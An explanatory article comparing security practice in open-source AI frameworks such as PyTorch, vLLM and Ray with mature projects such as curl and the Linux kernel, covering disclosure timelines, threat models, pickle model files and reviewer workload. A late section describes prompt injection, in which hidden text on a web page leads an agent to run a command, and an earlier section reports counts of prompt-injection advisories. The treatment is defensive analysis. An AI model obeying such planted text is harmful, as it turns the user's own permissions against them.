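# Security assurance in open-source AI tools and in older software ecosystems

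## AI frameworks, mature packages and the path of a security fix

Security assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence and procedure, that software resists attack and that its maintainers fix its flaws. A maintainer is a person with authority to accept changes to a project and publish its releases. The definition of assurance follows *Security Assurance*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where it means "grounds for justified confidence" that a security claim holds or will hold. NIST also defines an assurance case as a structured set of arguments and the evidence behind them. For a software package, most of that evidence is a written policy for handling reports of flaws and a public record of which flaws people found and when a fixed release came out.

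Many open-source AI tools went from research code or hobby projects to widely used infrastructure in a few years. The maintainers of older software on the same servers, such as the Linux kernel, have had decades to accumulate a security record and change their procedures after failures.

The security of a tool is separate from the behaviour of the model it runs. If a user persuades a chatbot to give dangerous instructions, the problem lies in the model. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of 529 flaws in language-model software, call this field "content safety" and observe that most security research has focused on it, leaving the software underneath less studied. PyTorch, a library for building and training models, by contrast had a flaw in the software itself. According to OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), an attacker could craft a checkpoint, the file that stores a trained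 model's parameters, so that loading it corrupted memory, even in a restricted loading mode and even if the user never ran the model. The advisory rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10.

Some cases are hard to classify. If an application runs a model's text as code without checking it, the software has a flaw, although the model wrote the text. PyTorch's developers warn in their *SECURITY.md* that "Pytorch models are programs", which puts part of the responsibility on whoever chooses to load one. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) take a much broader view in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*. They count as an AI security issue any condition, hostile or accidental, that undermines the trustworthiness of AI systems. They sort these issues into four themes, and two of them, models and data, fall largely outside the security of tools.

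### The layers of open-source AI software

An AI framework is open-source software that people use to train, run, connect or build on AI models, as distinct from the models themselves. The frameworks form layers:

- Training libraries supply the mathematical operations with which developers build and train models. PyTorch, which began at Facebook, and Google's TensorFlow are the best known.
- Inference frameworks load a trained model and run it. vLLM serves many users at once, typically from data-centre hardware. llama.cpp runs language models on consumer machines, and Ollama downloads models and serves them locally.
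- Gateways and agent builders connect models to other software. LiteLLM is a gateway, a proxy that gives programs one interface to many different models. Langflow lets a user assemble model calls and tools into a workflow on a visual canvas.
- Applications, such as the chat interfaces AnythingLLM and Open WebUI, are what the end user sees.

A single installation may contain all four. A chat application sends a request to a gateway, which forwards it to an inference server, which may depend on PyTorch. A flaw low in the stack can therefore affect users who have never heard of the component that contains it.

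Wang and colleagues divided the flaws slightly differently. They placed 50.3% of their 529 flaws in an application layer that includes gateways and agent builders, and 42.7% in a model layer that covers training and inference. The flaws come from 75 projects and date from January 2023 to October 2024. The researchers drew them from a set of candidates, about two thirds of which came from huntr, a platform that pays people for finding flaws in AI software. The percentages therefore partly reflect where bounty hunters chose to look.

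Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp in March 2023, when PyTorch and TensorFlow were already years old. He wrote in the original notes that he had "no idea if it works correctly" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*).

### The comparison group

A mature package is a long-established open-source package, which must also have a written security process and supported release lines. The main examples here are OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic; the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system; and curl, a tool and library for transferring data over networks. The discussion also covers two package ecosystems: Python's, centred on the Python Package Index (PyPI), and npm's, for JavaScript. Developers install other people's code from these registries, which hold packages of every age and quality.

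PyPI distributes PyTorch, vLLM, LiteLLM and Langflow alongside older Python packages, so the registry's safeguards and weaknesses affect both groups. Not all AI frameworks are short of money and staff. The PyTorch Foundation, the non-profit that hosts PyTorch and now vLLM, reported 16 new members in its review of 2025, including Dell and Qualcomm. Developers made 4,415 changes to PyTorch's code in the second quarter of 2026, according to the foundation's *Driving the Future of Open Source AI* (2026).

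Many older software projects have far less money and staff. GNOME, a Linux desktop environment from the 1990s, has relied on one person to track its security reports since November 2020. That person announced in GNOME (2026) that they would stop tracking new reports on November 1, 2026, and had no successor at the time of writing. Many packages outside AI have a single unpaid maintainer. CPANSec, the security group for Perl's package archive, says one reason for not publishing flaws immediately is that many open-source developers are volunteers working in their spare time. A difference between an AI framework and a mature package may therefore come from money or staffing and have little to do with AI.

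### From vulnerable release to installed fix

A flaw reaches users on date V, with the first release that contains it. Whoever finds it, possibly years later, usually reports it privately to the maintainers, on date R. The project's security policy, often a file named SECURITY.md, gives the address for reports. *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson, 2026) advises every project to publish such a policy and to consider a confidential channel, so that reports do not leak before a fix exists. Under curl's disclosure policy, reports go through the website HackerOne to a handful of trusted people, with GitHub as an alternative for less severe flaws. People who find flaws in vLLM can use GitHub's private reporting form, while those who find flaws in the Linux kernel email the maintainers of the affected part.

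The maintainers then triage the report, which means deciding whether it describes a real flaw in their software and how serious the flaw is. They reach a decision on date T. vLLM's *Vulnerability Management* assigns this work to a named team, which also drafts the public notice and coordinates its release with the fix. Someone then writes a patch, a code change that removes the flaw, and has it ready on date P. Most users cannot use the patch until the maintainers publish a release that includes it, on date F.

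Date D is the day the flaw becomes public. When disclosure is orderly, this happens through an advisory, a notice that describes the flaw and lists the affected and fixed versions. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, describes the project's process in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). About a week before a release, the curl team sends the fix to a private mailing list of operating-system distributors so that they can prepare their own updates. On release day the team publishes the fixed version and the details of the flaw together, so F and D coincide. vLLM adopted advance notice in August 2025, initially only for distributors of open-source operating systems (Sidhpurwala, 2025, *Security pre-notification policy for vLLM project*). On paper, the young AI framework and the mature package now handle advance notice in much the same way.

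The path ends when a user installs the fixed version, on date U. This date varies by installation, and some installations are never updated. Willis (2025), writing for Google's security research team Project Zero, notes that many people call the delay between F and U the "patch gap". Willis also describes an earlier delay, between a supplier releasing a fix and the makers of products that contain the supplier's code adding it to those products. Layered AI software has the same problem, because a fix in a training library may have to pass through an inference framework before it reaches the person running a chat application.

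### Coordinated disclosure

Under coordinated disclosure, a finder reports a flaw privately and gives the maintainer a fixed period, commonly 90 days, before publishing it. This limits D, because with a 90-day deadline the flaw becomes public no later than R + 90, whether or not it has been fixed. Maintainers get time to work before attackers can read the report, and the deadline stops them from leaving it unaddressed indefinitely. Project Zero adds 30 days for users to install the fix if the maintainers meet the 90-day deadline. Since July 2025 it has also been trying out an early notice that names the affected product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, without technical details.

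The practice assumes that discoveries are scarce, as Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a study of how AI systems find and fix software flaws, point out. Secrecy protects users only while nobody else finds the same flaw. Lbath and colleagues cite an older estimate that others rediscover about 5.7% of privately held flaws each year. Cheap AI tools have put that assumption in doubt, and several older projects changed their rules in 2026:

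- The Linux kernel developers went furthest. In the Linux kernel's *Security bugs* document they tell anyone who found a bug with AI help to treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day. Reporters should still withhold the code that triggers the bug. For other secret bugs, the developers will delay a finished fix by at most 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases.
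- CPANSec halved its default period from 28 days to 14, with extensions for authors who ask.
- GNOME went from 90 days to 30 for issues reported from August 2026, whether or not AI found them.

GNOME's reasons concerned its maintainers' habits more than attackers. Maintainers either fixed a flaw within about three weeks or did not fix it at all, so they did not use most of the 90 days to work on fixes. Publishing a flaw sometimes led outside contributors to attempt a fix. The same announcement calls the kernel's rule "pretty extreme" and unkind to maintainers who might feel they had to drop everything. CPANSec considers both instant publication and secrecy unfair, because the first burdens volunteers and the second denies users the chance to protect themselves from attackers who may already know about the flaw.

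### The public records

Three public records supply most of the dates that researchers use. One is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the standard list of disclosed security flaws, in which each entry has an identifier such as CVE-2016-0755. The MITRE Corporation maintains the list with US government sponsorship, and other authorised organisations, including curl, also assign identifiers. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 new CVE records from January to October 2026, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025.

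The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) takes in every CVE, typically within an hour, and has traditionally added a severity score and a list of affected products (NIST, *CVEs and the NVD Process*). Since April 15, 2026, its staff have added those details only to priority flaws, such as those attackers are known to exploit, because NIST could no longer keep up with submissions (NIST, 2026).

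GitHub's Advisory Database links security flaws to particular packages so that GitHub's Dependabot service can alert projects that depend on those packages. GitHub's staff review some advisories by hand, and Dependabot sends no alerts for unreviewed ones, according to GitHub's *About global security advisories*. In *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline*, Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) found that 23,563 of 288,604 advisories (about 8%) had been reviewed by August 2025. Many of the rest concern software outside the ecosystems GitHub covers, so their number does not measure a backlog.

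### Four intervals

With a date for each event, the intervals are simple differences:

- Exposure window = F − V, from the first vulnerable release to the first fixed one.
- Time to fix = F − R, from the private report to the first release with the fix.
- Disclosure-to-patch lag = F − D, from public disclosure to the fixed release. It is negative when the fix comes first.
- User's delay = U − F, from the fixed release to its installation on a given machine.

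In a hypothetical case, an inference framework ships a release with a flaw in the code that loads model files, and a researcher reports it almost a year later.

| Event | Symbol | Invented date | Days since V |
|---|---|---|---|
| First vulnerable release | V | March 3, 2025 | 0 |
| Private report | R | February 26, 2026 | 360 |
| Triage decision | T | March 2, 2026 | 364 |
| Patch ready | P | March 20, 2026 | 382 |
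| Fixed release | F | April 7, 2026 | 400 |
| Public advisory | D | April 10, 2026 | 403 |
| One user installs the fix | U | June 6, 2026 | 460 |

The exposure window is 400 days, the time to fix is 40 days, the disclosure-to-patch lag is minus 3 days and this user's delay is 60 days. A critic could accurately quote the first figure, and the project's publicist the third. For 360 of the 400 days, nobody had told the maintainers about the flaw, so the long window mostly reflects how well the flaw was hidden. The lag is negative because the researcher waited until after the patch to publish. If the researcher had posted the flaw publicly on February 26 and every other date had stayed the same, the lag would have been plus 40 days, even though the maintainers worked at the same speed.

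In real records, D can have several values. Segal and colleagues list separate fields for the publication dates of the project's own advisory, the GitHub entry and the NVD entry. A lag of a few days can change sign depending on which date is used. Published studies also measure different intervals, so their figures are not directly comparable.

A project's age particularly distorts the exposure window. vLLM dates from 2023, so no flaw in it can yet have an exposure window of four years, while a flaw in curl, first released in the 1990s, can have one of more than twenty. Younger software will look better on this measure regardless of how its maintainers behave. Time to fix does not have this bias, but researchers can calculate it only for fixed flaws. A report that maintainers ignore has an R but no F, so it drops out of the average unless researchers account for it.

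## Which flaws a project accepts as its own

Some reports never lead to a fixed release because the maintainers decide the behaviour is intended. They judge it against a threat model, a statement of which people and machines the developers trust and where users may run the software. Software has a flaw if an outsider can make it do something that only trusted people should be able to do, but the maintainers may call the same action normal use when a trusted person does it. A program built to run commands is working correctly when it runs one, but an image viewer that runs a command when it opens a photograph has a serious flaw.

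Without a written threat model, the reporter and the maintainers may discover only during triage that they disagree about it. A written one settles many reports in advance, but it also gives maintainers a ready reason to reject reports of problems that harm users in practice.

### Four written policies

Ray, developed by the company Anyscale, is an open-source framework that spreads Python programs, including AI training jobs, over a group of machines called a cluster. In Ray's *Security*, the developers warn that Ray "allows any clients to run arbitrary code". They expect users to keep it on an isolated network and give it only trusted code. Whoever supplies the machines must control access to that network, and the programs' writers must decide which programs to keep apart. Ray does not isolate jobs within a cluster, so teams that do not trust each other need separate clusters.

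PyTorch's SECURITY.md, which also contains the warning that models are programs, has a similar policy on the features for training across several machines. The developers intend these features for internal networks only. The features neither check who is connecting nor encrypt what they send, so anyone on the network can run code on the machines involved.

curl's disclosure policy includes a list of problems that the team does not normally treat as security flaws. Among them are faults that appear only when a programmer uses the library against its documentation, transfers that never end, and bugs in experimental features that are off by default. The team also sets a higher bar for attacks by someone already on the local machine or network, who could probably do worse things without curl's help. Ray's developers reason in much the same way about anyone who has reached a cluster. The two projects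 draw the boundary in different places, however. curl's developers assume that the server at the other end of a connection may be hostile, while Ray's assume that everyone who can connect is friendly.

The Linux kernel developers exclude far less. Under the CVE-assignment procedure they adopted in February 2024, they assume that almost any kernel bug might be exploitable, and that this is often not evident when someone fixes it. They therefore assign CVEs very freely, normally once a fix has reached a stable release. This avoids many arguments about what counts as a flaw, but it leaves users with a long list of CVEs, many of which do not affect them.

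The two mature packages thus differ from each other at least as much as either differs from the AI frameworks. Ray's and PyTorch's developers both leave the security of the network to the user.

### Ordinary weaknesses in AI software

Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, examined which mistakes lie behind the flaws that projects do publish. They searched GitHub's Advisory Database for entries from January 2025 to January 2026 that mention language models or related companies and tools, and found 295. Most advisories carry labels from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard catalogue of the mistakes that cause security flaws. These were the seven most frequent labels:

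| Weakness | What goes wrong | Advisories |
|---|---|---|
| Code injection | An attacker's text becomes part of code that the program runs | 24 |
| Unsafe deserialization | The program rebuilds objects from data that an attacker controls | 22 |
| Command injection, general | An attacker's text becomes part of a command | 22 |
| Command injection, operating system | The same, with a command to the operating system | 19 |
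| Cross-site scripting | An attacker's script runs in another user's browser | 19 |
| Path traversal | A crafted file name reaches files outside the permitted folder | 18 |
| Inefficient regular expression | A crafted text makes a pattern search run for a very long time | 14 |

All of these weaknesses are older than language models, and Shifat and colleagues found no new class of mistake in the code. Injection flaws dominate only when counted together. The most common single label covers about 8% of the advisories, and the full set contains 99 different labels.

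The method could easily have missed a new class of flaw. People who write advisories choose labels from an existing catalogue, so a new kind of mistake would show up as a missing or badly fitting label. *Security in the Wild*, a study of 50 advisories by Gomez-Rangel, Lee and Liu, found that 15 of the 29 advisories for inference frameworks had no label. The study attributes some of these gaps to features peculiar to language models, such as prefix caching, in which a server reuses work from an earlier request that began with the same text. The time this saves can reveal what someone else typed. But timing leaks are an old problem, and the unlabelled group also contained ordinary memory errors that nobody had classified. The study concludes that AI software amplifies existing risks and does not introduce entirely new classes of flaw.

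The types of flaw differed clearly between layers. In applications, the most common was server-side request forgery (6 of 21 advisories), in which an attacker makes a server fetch an address of the attacker's choosing, perhaps inside a private network. Chat applications are prone to it because they fetch web pages to give the model more context. Another 5 advisories concerned cross-site scripting. In inference frameworks, 10 of the 29 advisories described ways to crash or overload the software, and 7 described ways to run code on the machine. The usual causes were memory errors and unsafe deserialization. All but two of those 29 advisories came from vLLM and llama.cpp, so the figures mostly reflect those two projects rather than inference frameworks in general.

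Shifat and colleagues also labelled 100 of their advisories by hand, using a list of ten risks in language-model applications from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. They could give an advisory more than one label. They labelled 44 as supply chain, which covers compromised models, data, tools and dependencies; 20 as excessive agency, meaning that a model has more power to act than it should; and 18 as prompt injection, in which hostile text changes what a model does. The supply-chain label is very broad, and they applied it even to an ordinary code-injection flaw in spacy-llm, a Python package.

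Ten of the 18 prompt-injection advisories also involved excessive agency. In one typical sequence, an attacker's text influences the model, the model passes part of it to a tool, and the tool runs it as a command. The CWE label describes only the last step, which is ordinary command injection. GitHub's advisories have no field to show that a model was involved.

Shifat and colleagues counted advisories by ecosystem, which gave 296 entries, one more than the number of advisories. At the time of the study, 237 entries were resolved and 59 were not. About 19% were unresolved in each of PyPI and npm, compared with 10 of 22 for Go packages. The researchers did not compare these projects with non-AI software, so the figures don't show whether AI projects leave more flaws open. The unresolved entries include both flaws that maintainers had refused to fix and flaws they had not finished fixing.

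### Model files that run code

A trained model consists mostly of large arrays of numbers. PyTorch users have traditionally saved these arrays with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding objects, and an instruction can call a Python function with chosen arguments. This lets pickle store almost any kind of object, but it also lets an attacker write a file that calls a function for running commands. The commands run when the victim loads the file, even if the victim never uses the model.

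PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change*, a forum post of November 2024, calls this "inherently unsafe." The developers already offered a restricted mode, which users switched on with `weights_only=True`. According to the PyTorch documentation, this mode lets a file import only the functions needed to rebuild plain arrays and some other basic types. The developers had warned since version 2.4 that they would make this mode the default, and they did so for all users in version 2.6, released on January 29, 2025. The release announcement describes the switch as a security improvement that breaks compatibility, since some older programs had relied on loading more complicated objects.

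On April 18, 2025, a public advisory, OSV's *CVE-2025-32434*, revealed that in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier a model file could run commands even in restricted mode. Ji'an Zhou, who found the flaw, argued that PyTorch's documentation presented this mode as safe and that users relied on it for that reason. Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434* reproduces the report, which the maintainers accepted. If the file had run the same commands in unrestricted mode, they could have pointed to their warning that models are programs. Because they had promised that restricted mode was safe, its failure counted as PyTorch's own flaw. Version 2.6.0, released 79 days before the advisory, already contained the fix.

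The memory-corrupting checkpoint flaw described earlier was a second bypass. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (January 2026) lists 2.10.0 as the fixed version. The new default was still an improvement, because each bypass depended on a particular bug that the developers could fix, whereas the old default let any pickle file run code by design.

PyTorch's developers later tightened another default, for a feature that downloads models and the code needed to run them from online repositories. According to the release notes in *pypi torch 2.11.0*, the feature used to run code from untrusted repositories after only a warning, but now asks the user first.

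The safetensors format, developed by the AI company Hugging Face, avoids the problem with pickle. A safetensors file contains a header that gives the name, type, shape and position of each array, followed by raw numbers, and has no place for an instruction to call a function. According to Pyrastra's blog post *PyTorch 2.10 Is Out, Safetensors Joined the Foundation*, several of Hugging Face's libraries already use the format by default. It does not protect against program code that comes alongside a model, and the software that reads the file can still contain bugs. llama.cpp's GGUF is also a data format without pickle's instructions, yet Gomez-Rangel and colleagues report that crafted model files could corrupt memory in llama.cpp. If a data-only file does manage to run code, however, a project cannot describe that as intended behaviour.

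Older projects do not usually handle model weights, which is why Gomez-Rangel and colleagues describe malicious model files as a novel way to attack software. But browsers and media players have had to cope with malicious images and videos for decades. AI tools were unusual in that people habitually shared files in a format that could run code by design.

### The dispute over Ray's missing authentication

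In 2023 the security firm Bishop Fox reported that Ray had no authentication, so it did not check who was sending it work. The firm's advisory (Bishop Fox, 2023) covered versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0 and described two other flaws, which Anyscale says it fixed in version 2.8.1. According to TechTarget, Berenice Flores Garcia, a consultant at the firm, warned that outsiders could submit and delete jobs, retrieve sensitive information and run commands remotely. The missing authentication is listed as CVE-2023-48022.

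In *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), Anyscale wrote that Ray's lack of authentication was "not in our opinion a vulnerability, or even a bug". Ray runs whatever code its users send, so Anyscale argued that anyone who can reach the cluster can already run code there and gains nothing from a further weakness. The security boundary therefore has to lie outside the cluster, in the network. Anyscale also feared that users might rely on a login and neglect the network. It conceded that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add authentication later as an extra layer.

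NVD's *CVE-2023-48022* carries the label "Disputed" and gives Anyscale's position next to the description of the flaw.

The strongest argument against Anyscale comes from Oligo Security, a company that sells protection for software while it runs. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) agree that the design is safe on a trusted network, but object that many users ignore the warning and put Ray on the open internet, where attackers have used it since at least late 2023 to mine cryptocurrency and steal data. Because Anyscale never directly fixed the problem, these users had no corrected version to install. Oligo counted more than 230,000 exposed Ray servers in November 2025, compared with a few thousand when it did its original research, although some were decoys set up to attract attackers.

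Anyscale's argument about privileges holds only where users have set up a network boundary, and many never did. Attackers were already exploiting the missing boundary by late 2023, so the documentation alone was not protecting those users.

Two years after its promise, Anyscale added authentication in Ray 2.52.0. Every machine and user in a cluster shares a secret token, and Ray refuses requests that lack it. *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) described the feature as "opt-out", but users had to turn it on. The security company VulnCheck issued a new CVE for that default, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10, but withdrew it within a week at the request of MITRE, which maintains the CVE list. According to the notice in OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), the entry did not identify a valid vulnerability "based on the vendor's product security model" and conflicted with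 CVE-2023-48022, an older entry that stayed on the list as disputed.

Ray's developers did accept a related report. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, explains that a malicious web page could make Ray run commands on a programmer's own laptop. Researchers had found a way around Ray's check for keeping web pages out. As in the disputed case, a stranger's code ran on the machine, but this attack crossed a boundary that the developers had undertaken to defend. They fixed the flaw in version 2.52.0. In August 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Saglam notes that a token would also stop this attack. This weakens the company's 2023 argument, because authentication would protect even users who had kept Ray off the internet.

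Anyscale has since largely adopted its critics' position. By November 2026, the Ray documentation described authentication as on by default for local clusters from version 2.59 and for all clusters from version 2.61. Users can still turn it off, and the developers still warn that token authentication does not replace network protection.

### The flaw that vLLM's maintainers left unpatched

vLLM's maintainers handled CVE-2025-30165 differently, because they agreed that it was a flaw and published an advisory, but decided not to repair it. The flaw affects installations that spread one model over several machines using vLLM's older engine, known as V0. The secondary machines receive data from the primary one and unpack it with pickle. An attacker who has taken over the primary machine can therefore take over the others as well. An attacker on the same network might manage it without the primary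 machine, by redirecting the traffic. OSV's *CVE-2025-30165* (2025) gives a severity of 8.0 out of 10.

The maintainers did not fix the flaw because the V0 engine had been off by default since version 0.8.0, they did not expect many people to use it across several machines, and a fix would have required invasive changes. They advised anyone running V0 across several machines to keep it on a secure network, and noted that the newer V1 engine did not have the flaw.

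Gomez-Rangel and colleagues object that the decision was subjective and that users may run software in ways its maintainers do not expect. They think maintainers should ideally deal with even minor flaws. They describe the affected version as "retired", which makes the decision look safer than it was. V0 was no longer the default in May 2025, but the current release still included it and users could choose it. curl's exclusion for experimental features would not clearly have covered V0, since it was the former default and presumably had regular users.

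On the other hand, working on an engine that the project was replacing would have taken time from the code most people ran, and an invasive repair could have introduced new bugs. The maintainers also stated openly what they would not fix, so users could move to V1 or isolate their machines. Users who read only the severity score or waited for an automatic update would not have known to do either.

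The public record later changed. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026), published in July 2026, lists version 0.10.0 as the fixed version, although its text still includes the maintainers' statement that they had decided not to fix the flaw. The entry does not show whether someone repaired the code or the project removed the affected part. It also lists versions 0.9.0 to 0.9.2 as vulnerable, whereas the original record ended at 0.8.5.post1. Users who checked their version against the original record could have wrongly concluded that 0.9.0 was safe.

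### Whether AI tools need a different approach

People who want a separate approach to AI software can point to the consequences of its flaws. In Lobe Chat, a chat application, a missing permission check gave outsiders access to chats, and in ChuanhuChatGPT a similar mistake exposed the secret key it used to reach a model. Gomez-Rangel and colleagues argue that such mistakes do more damage when a model is at the centre of an application, because a stolen key can give an attacker free use of the model and sometimes access to users' prompts. They recommend security tools that trace a flaw from one layer of AI software to the next. Shifat and colleagues recommend describing each flaw by both the mistake in the code and the way a model helps an attacker reach it.

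These additions are reasonable and leave the ordinary process in place. The remedies in the cases above were all familiar: restricting what a file can do, checking who is connecting, and validating input. Software outside AI has also been designed for trusted networks. One example is Redis, a database first released in 2009, which many users exposed to the internet anyway. In 2016 its developers changed the default so that a Redis server with no password and no explicit network settings refuses connections from other machines. Ray's developers made a comparable change a decade later.

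Prompt injection is harder to fit into the older pattern. Suppose a user asks an agent, a program in which a model chooses and carries out actions, to summarise a web page. The agent has permission to run commands for the user, and hidden text on the page causes the model to run one. The agent is doing what its developers built it to do, as Ray was, and they could argue that the user accepted the risk. But a trusted user started the session on a trusted machine, so a login or an isolated network might not have stopped the attack. The maintainers cannot fix the model's tendency to follow such text by changing the agent's code, but they can treat the model's output as untrusted, limit which commands it may run and ask the user before running risky ones. They therefore have to decide something that curl's developers rarely face, and state in their threat model whether it counts as a flaw in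 the agent when a stranger's text causes the model to run a command.

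## Who reviews security reports, and how many they can handle

Rules about what counts as a flaw only help if somebody has time to apply them. Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, estimates that a popular open-source project used to receive two or three bug reports a week, and a less popular one about one a month. Some projects now get hundreds at once, he told Axios (*AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, 2026).

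### The work in one report

Stenberg describes in *The pressure* (2026) how he handles a report on curl. He first checks whether the claim is true and how much it matters. If the flaw is real, he writes a patch, finds out when the bug entered the code, writes an advisory and discusses all of this with the reporter and the rest of the security team. Checking a claim usually means building the affected version and running the reporter's example to see if it misbehaves. Finding the first vulnerable release can mean searching through years of changes. Someone also has to test that the patch removes the flaw without breaking anything else.

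Rejecting a report takes less work than accepting one, but a maintainer may have to read the code closely to disprove a plausible false claim. Some reporters then keep arguing. Others cannot answer follow-up questions, Robinson said, because they relied on an AI tool to find the problem and do not understand it themselves.

AI tools have made part of this work easier. Reports now often include a working example that triggers the problem, once one of the hardest things for a reporter to produce. But they also run to hundreds of lines and are repetitive. Many come with a proposed patch. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg describes a batch of 45 claimed flaws that the AI company Anthropic sent to curl in November 2026. A few of the patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to analyse the report and write the fix. Publishing a fix creates further work, because researchers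 immediately run their AI tools on it to look for omissions and similar mistakes nearby.

The software a team uses to receive reports also affects how long each report takes to handle. curl's team moved from HackerOne to GitHub's private reporting form at the end of January 2026 and went back on March 1. In *curl security moves again* (2026), Stenberg complains that GitHub emailed the full text of each confidential report, with no way to turn this off. The team could not write notes hidden from the reporter, and automated tests did not run on the private copies of the code in which maintainers prepare fixes. vLLM's maintainers use the same form. Some of the complaints reflect curl's unusual habits, such as assigning its own CVE identifiers and publishing rejected reports, but the lack of automated tests would slow down any project that prepares fixes in these private copies.

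### Who does the work

curl's release of October 14, 2026 contained 24 security fixes, according to Stenberg's *curl 8.23.0*. At the time the security team had six members, one fewer than in July 2025. They also lead the project as a whole, reviewing other people's changes and deciding its direction. Membership is unpaid and by invitation, and some people turn the invitation down. Stenberg has worked on curl full time since 2019, with the support of the software company wolfSSL, and customers who buy support contracts pay for some of the team's time. No company owns curl, and it does not belong to a foundation.

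Reports on the Linux kernel go to the maintainers of the affected part, so many people share the work, though unevenly. GNOME relies on a single person despite its long record and written process, which shows that neither guarantees enough reviewers. Stenberg writes that he envies projects that once shipped a disastrous bug, because some of them then received enough money to hire several full-time engineers.

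The better-funded AI frameworks have institutional support. vLLM has its vulnerability team and the PyTorch Foundation, and Ray has Anyscale. llama.cpp began as Gerganov's own project, and the company he founded around it, ggml.ai, has since joined Hugging Face. Corporate backing makes it more likely that someone can read reports during paid working hours. But a company may pay its engineers mainly to add features, and neither a membership list nor a count of code changes shows how many hours are spent on security.

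A chat application written by one volunteer has none of this support. Its author is in much the same position as the sole maintainer of an old Perl package, except that the application may hold its users' secret keys and conversations. So the most useful comparison of review capacity is probably between funded and unfunded projects, whatever their age or subject.

### What maintainers said about bounty reports

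Ayala, Ngo and Garcia (2024), in *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review...*, asked maintainers directly about reviewing security reports. They recruited participants mainly through huntr, a platform for bug bounties, which are payments for reporting genuine flaws. huntr also supplied many of the AI flaws in Wang and colleagues' survey. It originally accepted reports on any GitHub project but has covered only AI and machine-learning projects since November 30, 2023. Most participants came from the earlier period, so they maintained open-source software of all kinds.

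The study had three parts, all carried out in the first five months of 2024:

- In the first survey, 51 maintainers listed what they found beneficial and difficult about reviewing bounty reports, and which platform features they used or wanted. Two researchers sorted the answers into 40 characteristics.
- In the second, 90 maintainers rated the importance of each characteristic on a five-point scale. The researchers widened the recruitment here to projects that had used other bounty services, such as HackerOne.
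- The researchers then interviewed 17 people from the first survey, for 53 minutes on average, about the reasons for their answers.

Averages of five-point ratings can mislead, because the step from "slightly" to "moderately" important may not equal the step from "very" to "extremely". Ayala and colleagues therefore looked only at which of two characteristics each maintainer rated higher. From these comparisons they estimated a worth, π, for each characteristic. In their model, the probability that a maintainer prefers characteristic j to characteristic k is π<sub>j</sub> / (π<sub>j</sub> + π<sub>k</sub>). If one characteristic has a worth of 0.10 and another 0.05, the model predicts that maintainers will rank the first above the second two times out of three.

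The maintainers complained most about hunters who cared more about money or collecting CVEs than about making the software safer. Pressure to review reports came next, followed by reports without a working example or test case. Poor communication from hunters mattered least. The maintainers particularly valued private disclosure and the visibility that the process brought their projects. They most wanted to be able to ask security experts for help and to see better information about a hunter's reputation. Help with creating CVEs, which platforms already offered, ranked second to last among the useful features.

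All the maintainers recruited through huntr had confirmed at least one flaw there. This excluded people who ignored every report or received only false ones, who might well have complained more harshly. The study also predates the large rise in AI-written reports. Even so, it shows that maintainers in early 2024 already felt pressure to review reports and wanted help judging them more than help with paperwork.

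### A capacity calculation

Robinson told Axios that reviewing becomes a burden "if it takes a maintainer two to eight hours" of unbudgeted time. He gave that range only as an illustration, but an estimate from curl is similar. In July 2025 Stenberg wrote that each report occupied three or four team members for half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total.

The number of full-time people a project needs is the number of reports it receives in a month times the hours each report takes, divided by about 160, the working hours in a month. Suppose a team receives 7 reports in one month and 112 in a later one. The table uses Robinson's range and adds a project that receives 30 a month, roughly curl's rate in spring 2026.

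| Reports in the month | Hours at 2 per report | Hours at 8 per report | Full-time people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14 | 56 | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| 30 | 60 | 240 | 0.4 to 1.5 |
| 112 | 224 | 896 | 1.4 to 5.6 |

One person could handle the 7 reports alongside other duties. The 112 reports would occupy one to six people full-time. Hiring would not help quickly, because a new reviewer needs to know the code and has to earn the team's trust before seeing confidential reports.

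A team's size is a poor guide to its capacity. In 2025 Stenberg thought his colleagues might each have only three hours a week for curl. Five people at that rate provide about 65 hours a month, and his own weeks of around 50 hours add roughly 215, for about 280 in total. Thirty reports at eight hours each would take 240 of those hours. This fits his account from May 2026, when he was spending almost every day on reports, although by then more than one member of the team could work on curl full time.

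A small shortfall also adds up. A team that can handle 40 reports a month but receives 50 will have 60 waiting after half a year. For this reason, Stenberg tries to deal with reports as fast as they arrive. He also finds that a growing list of possible flaws takes a mental toll.

### curl's bounty and what followed

curl started its bounty with HackerOne in April 2019. It led to 87 confirmed flaws, for which the Internet Bug Bounty, an outside fund, paid more than $100,000. In most of those years more than 15% of reports turned out to describe real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5%. Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, blamed invented reports written by AI, a decline in the quality of the others, and reporters who exaggerated their findings but did not help to fix them. The bounty ended on January 31, 2026.

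By late February, reports to curl had dropped off considerably. From March, curl received more than ever, but they were mostly good. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) reported that by April 22 the share of reports confirmed had returned to 15 or 16%, at about twice the 2025 volume. By late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate.

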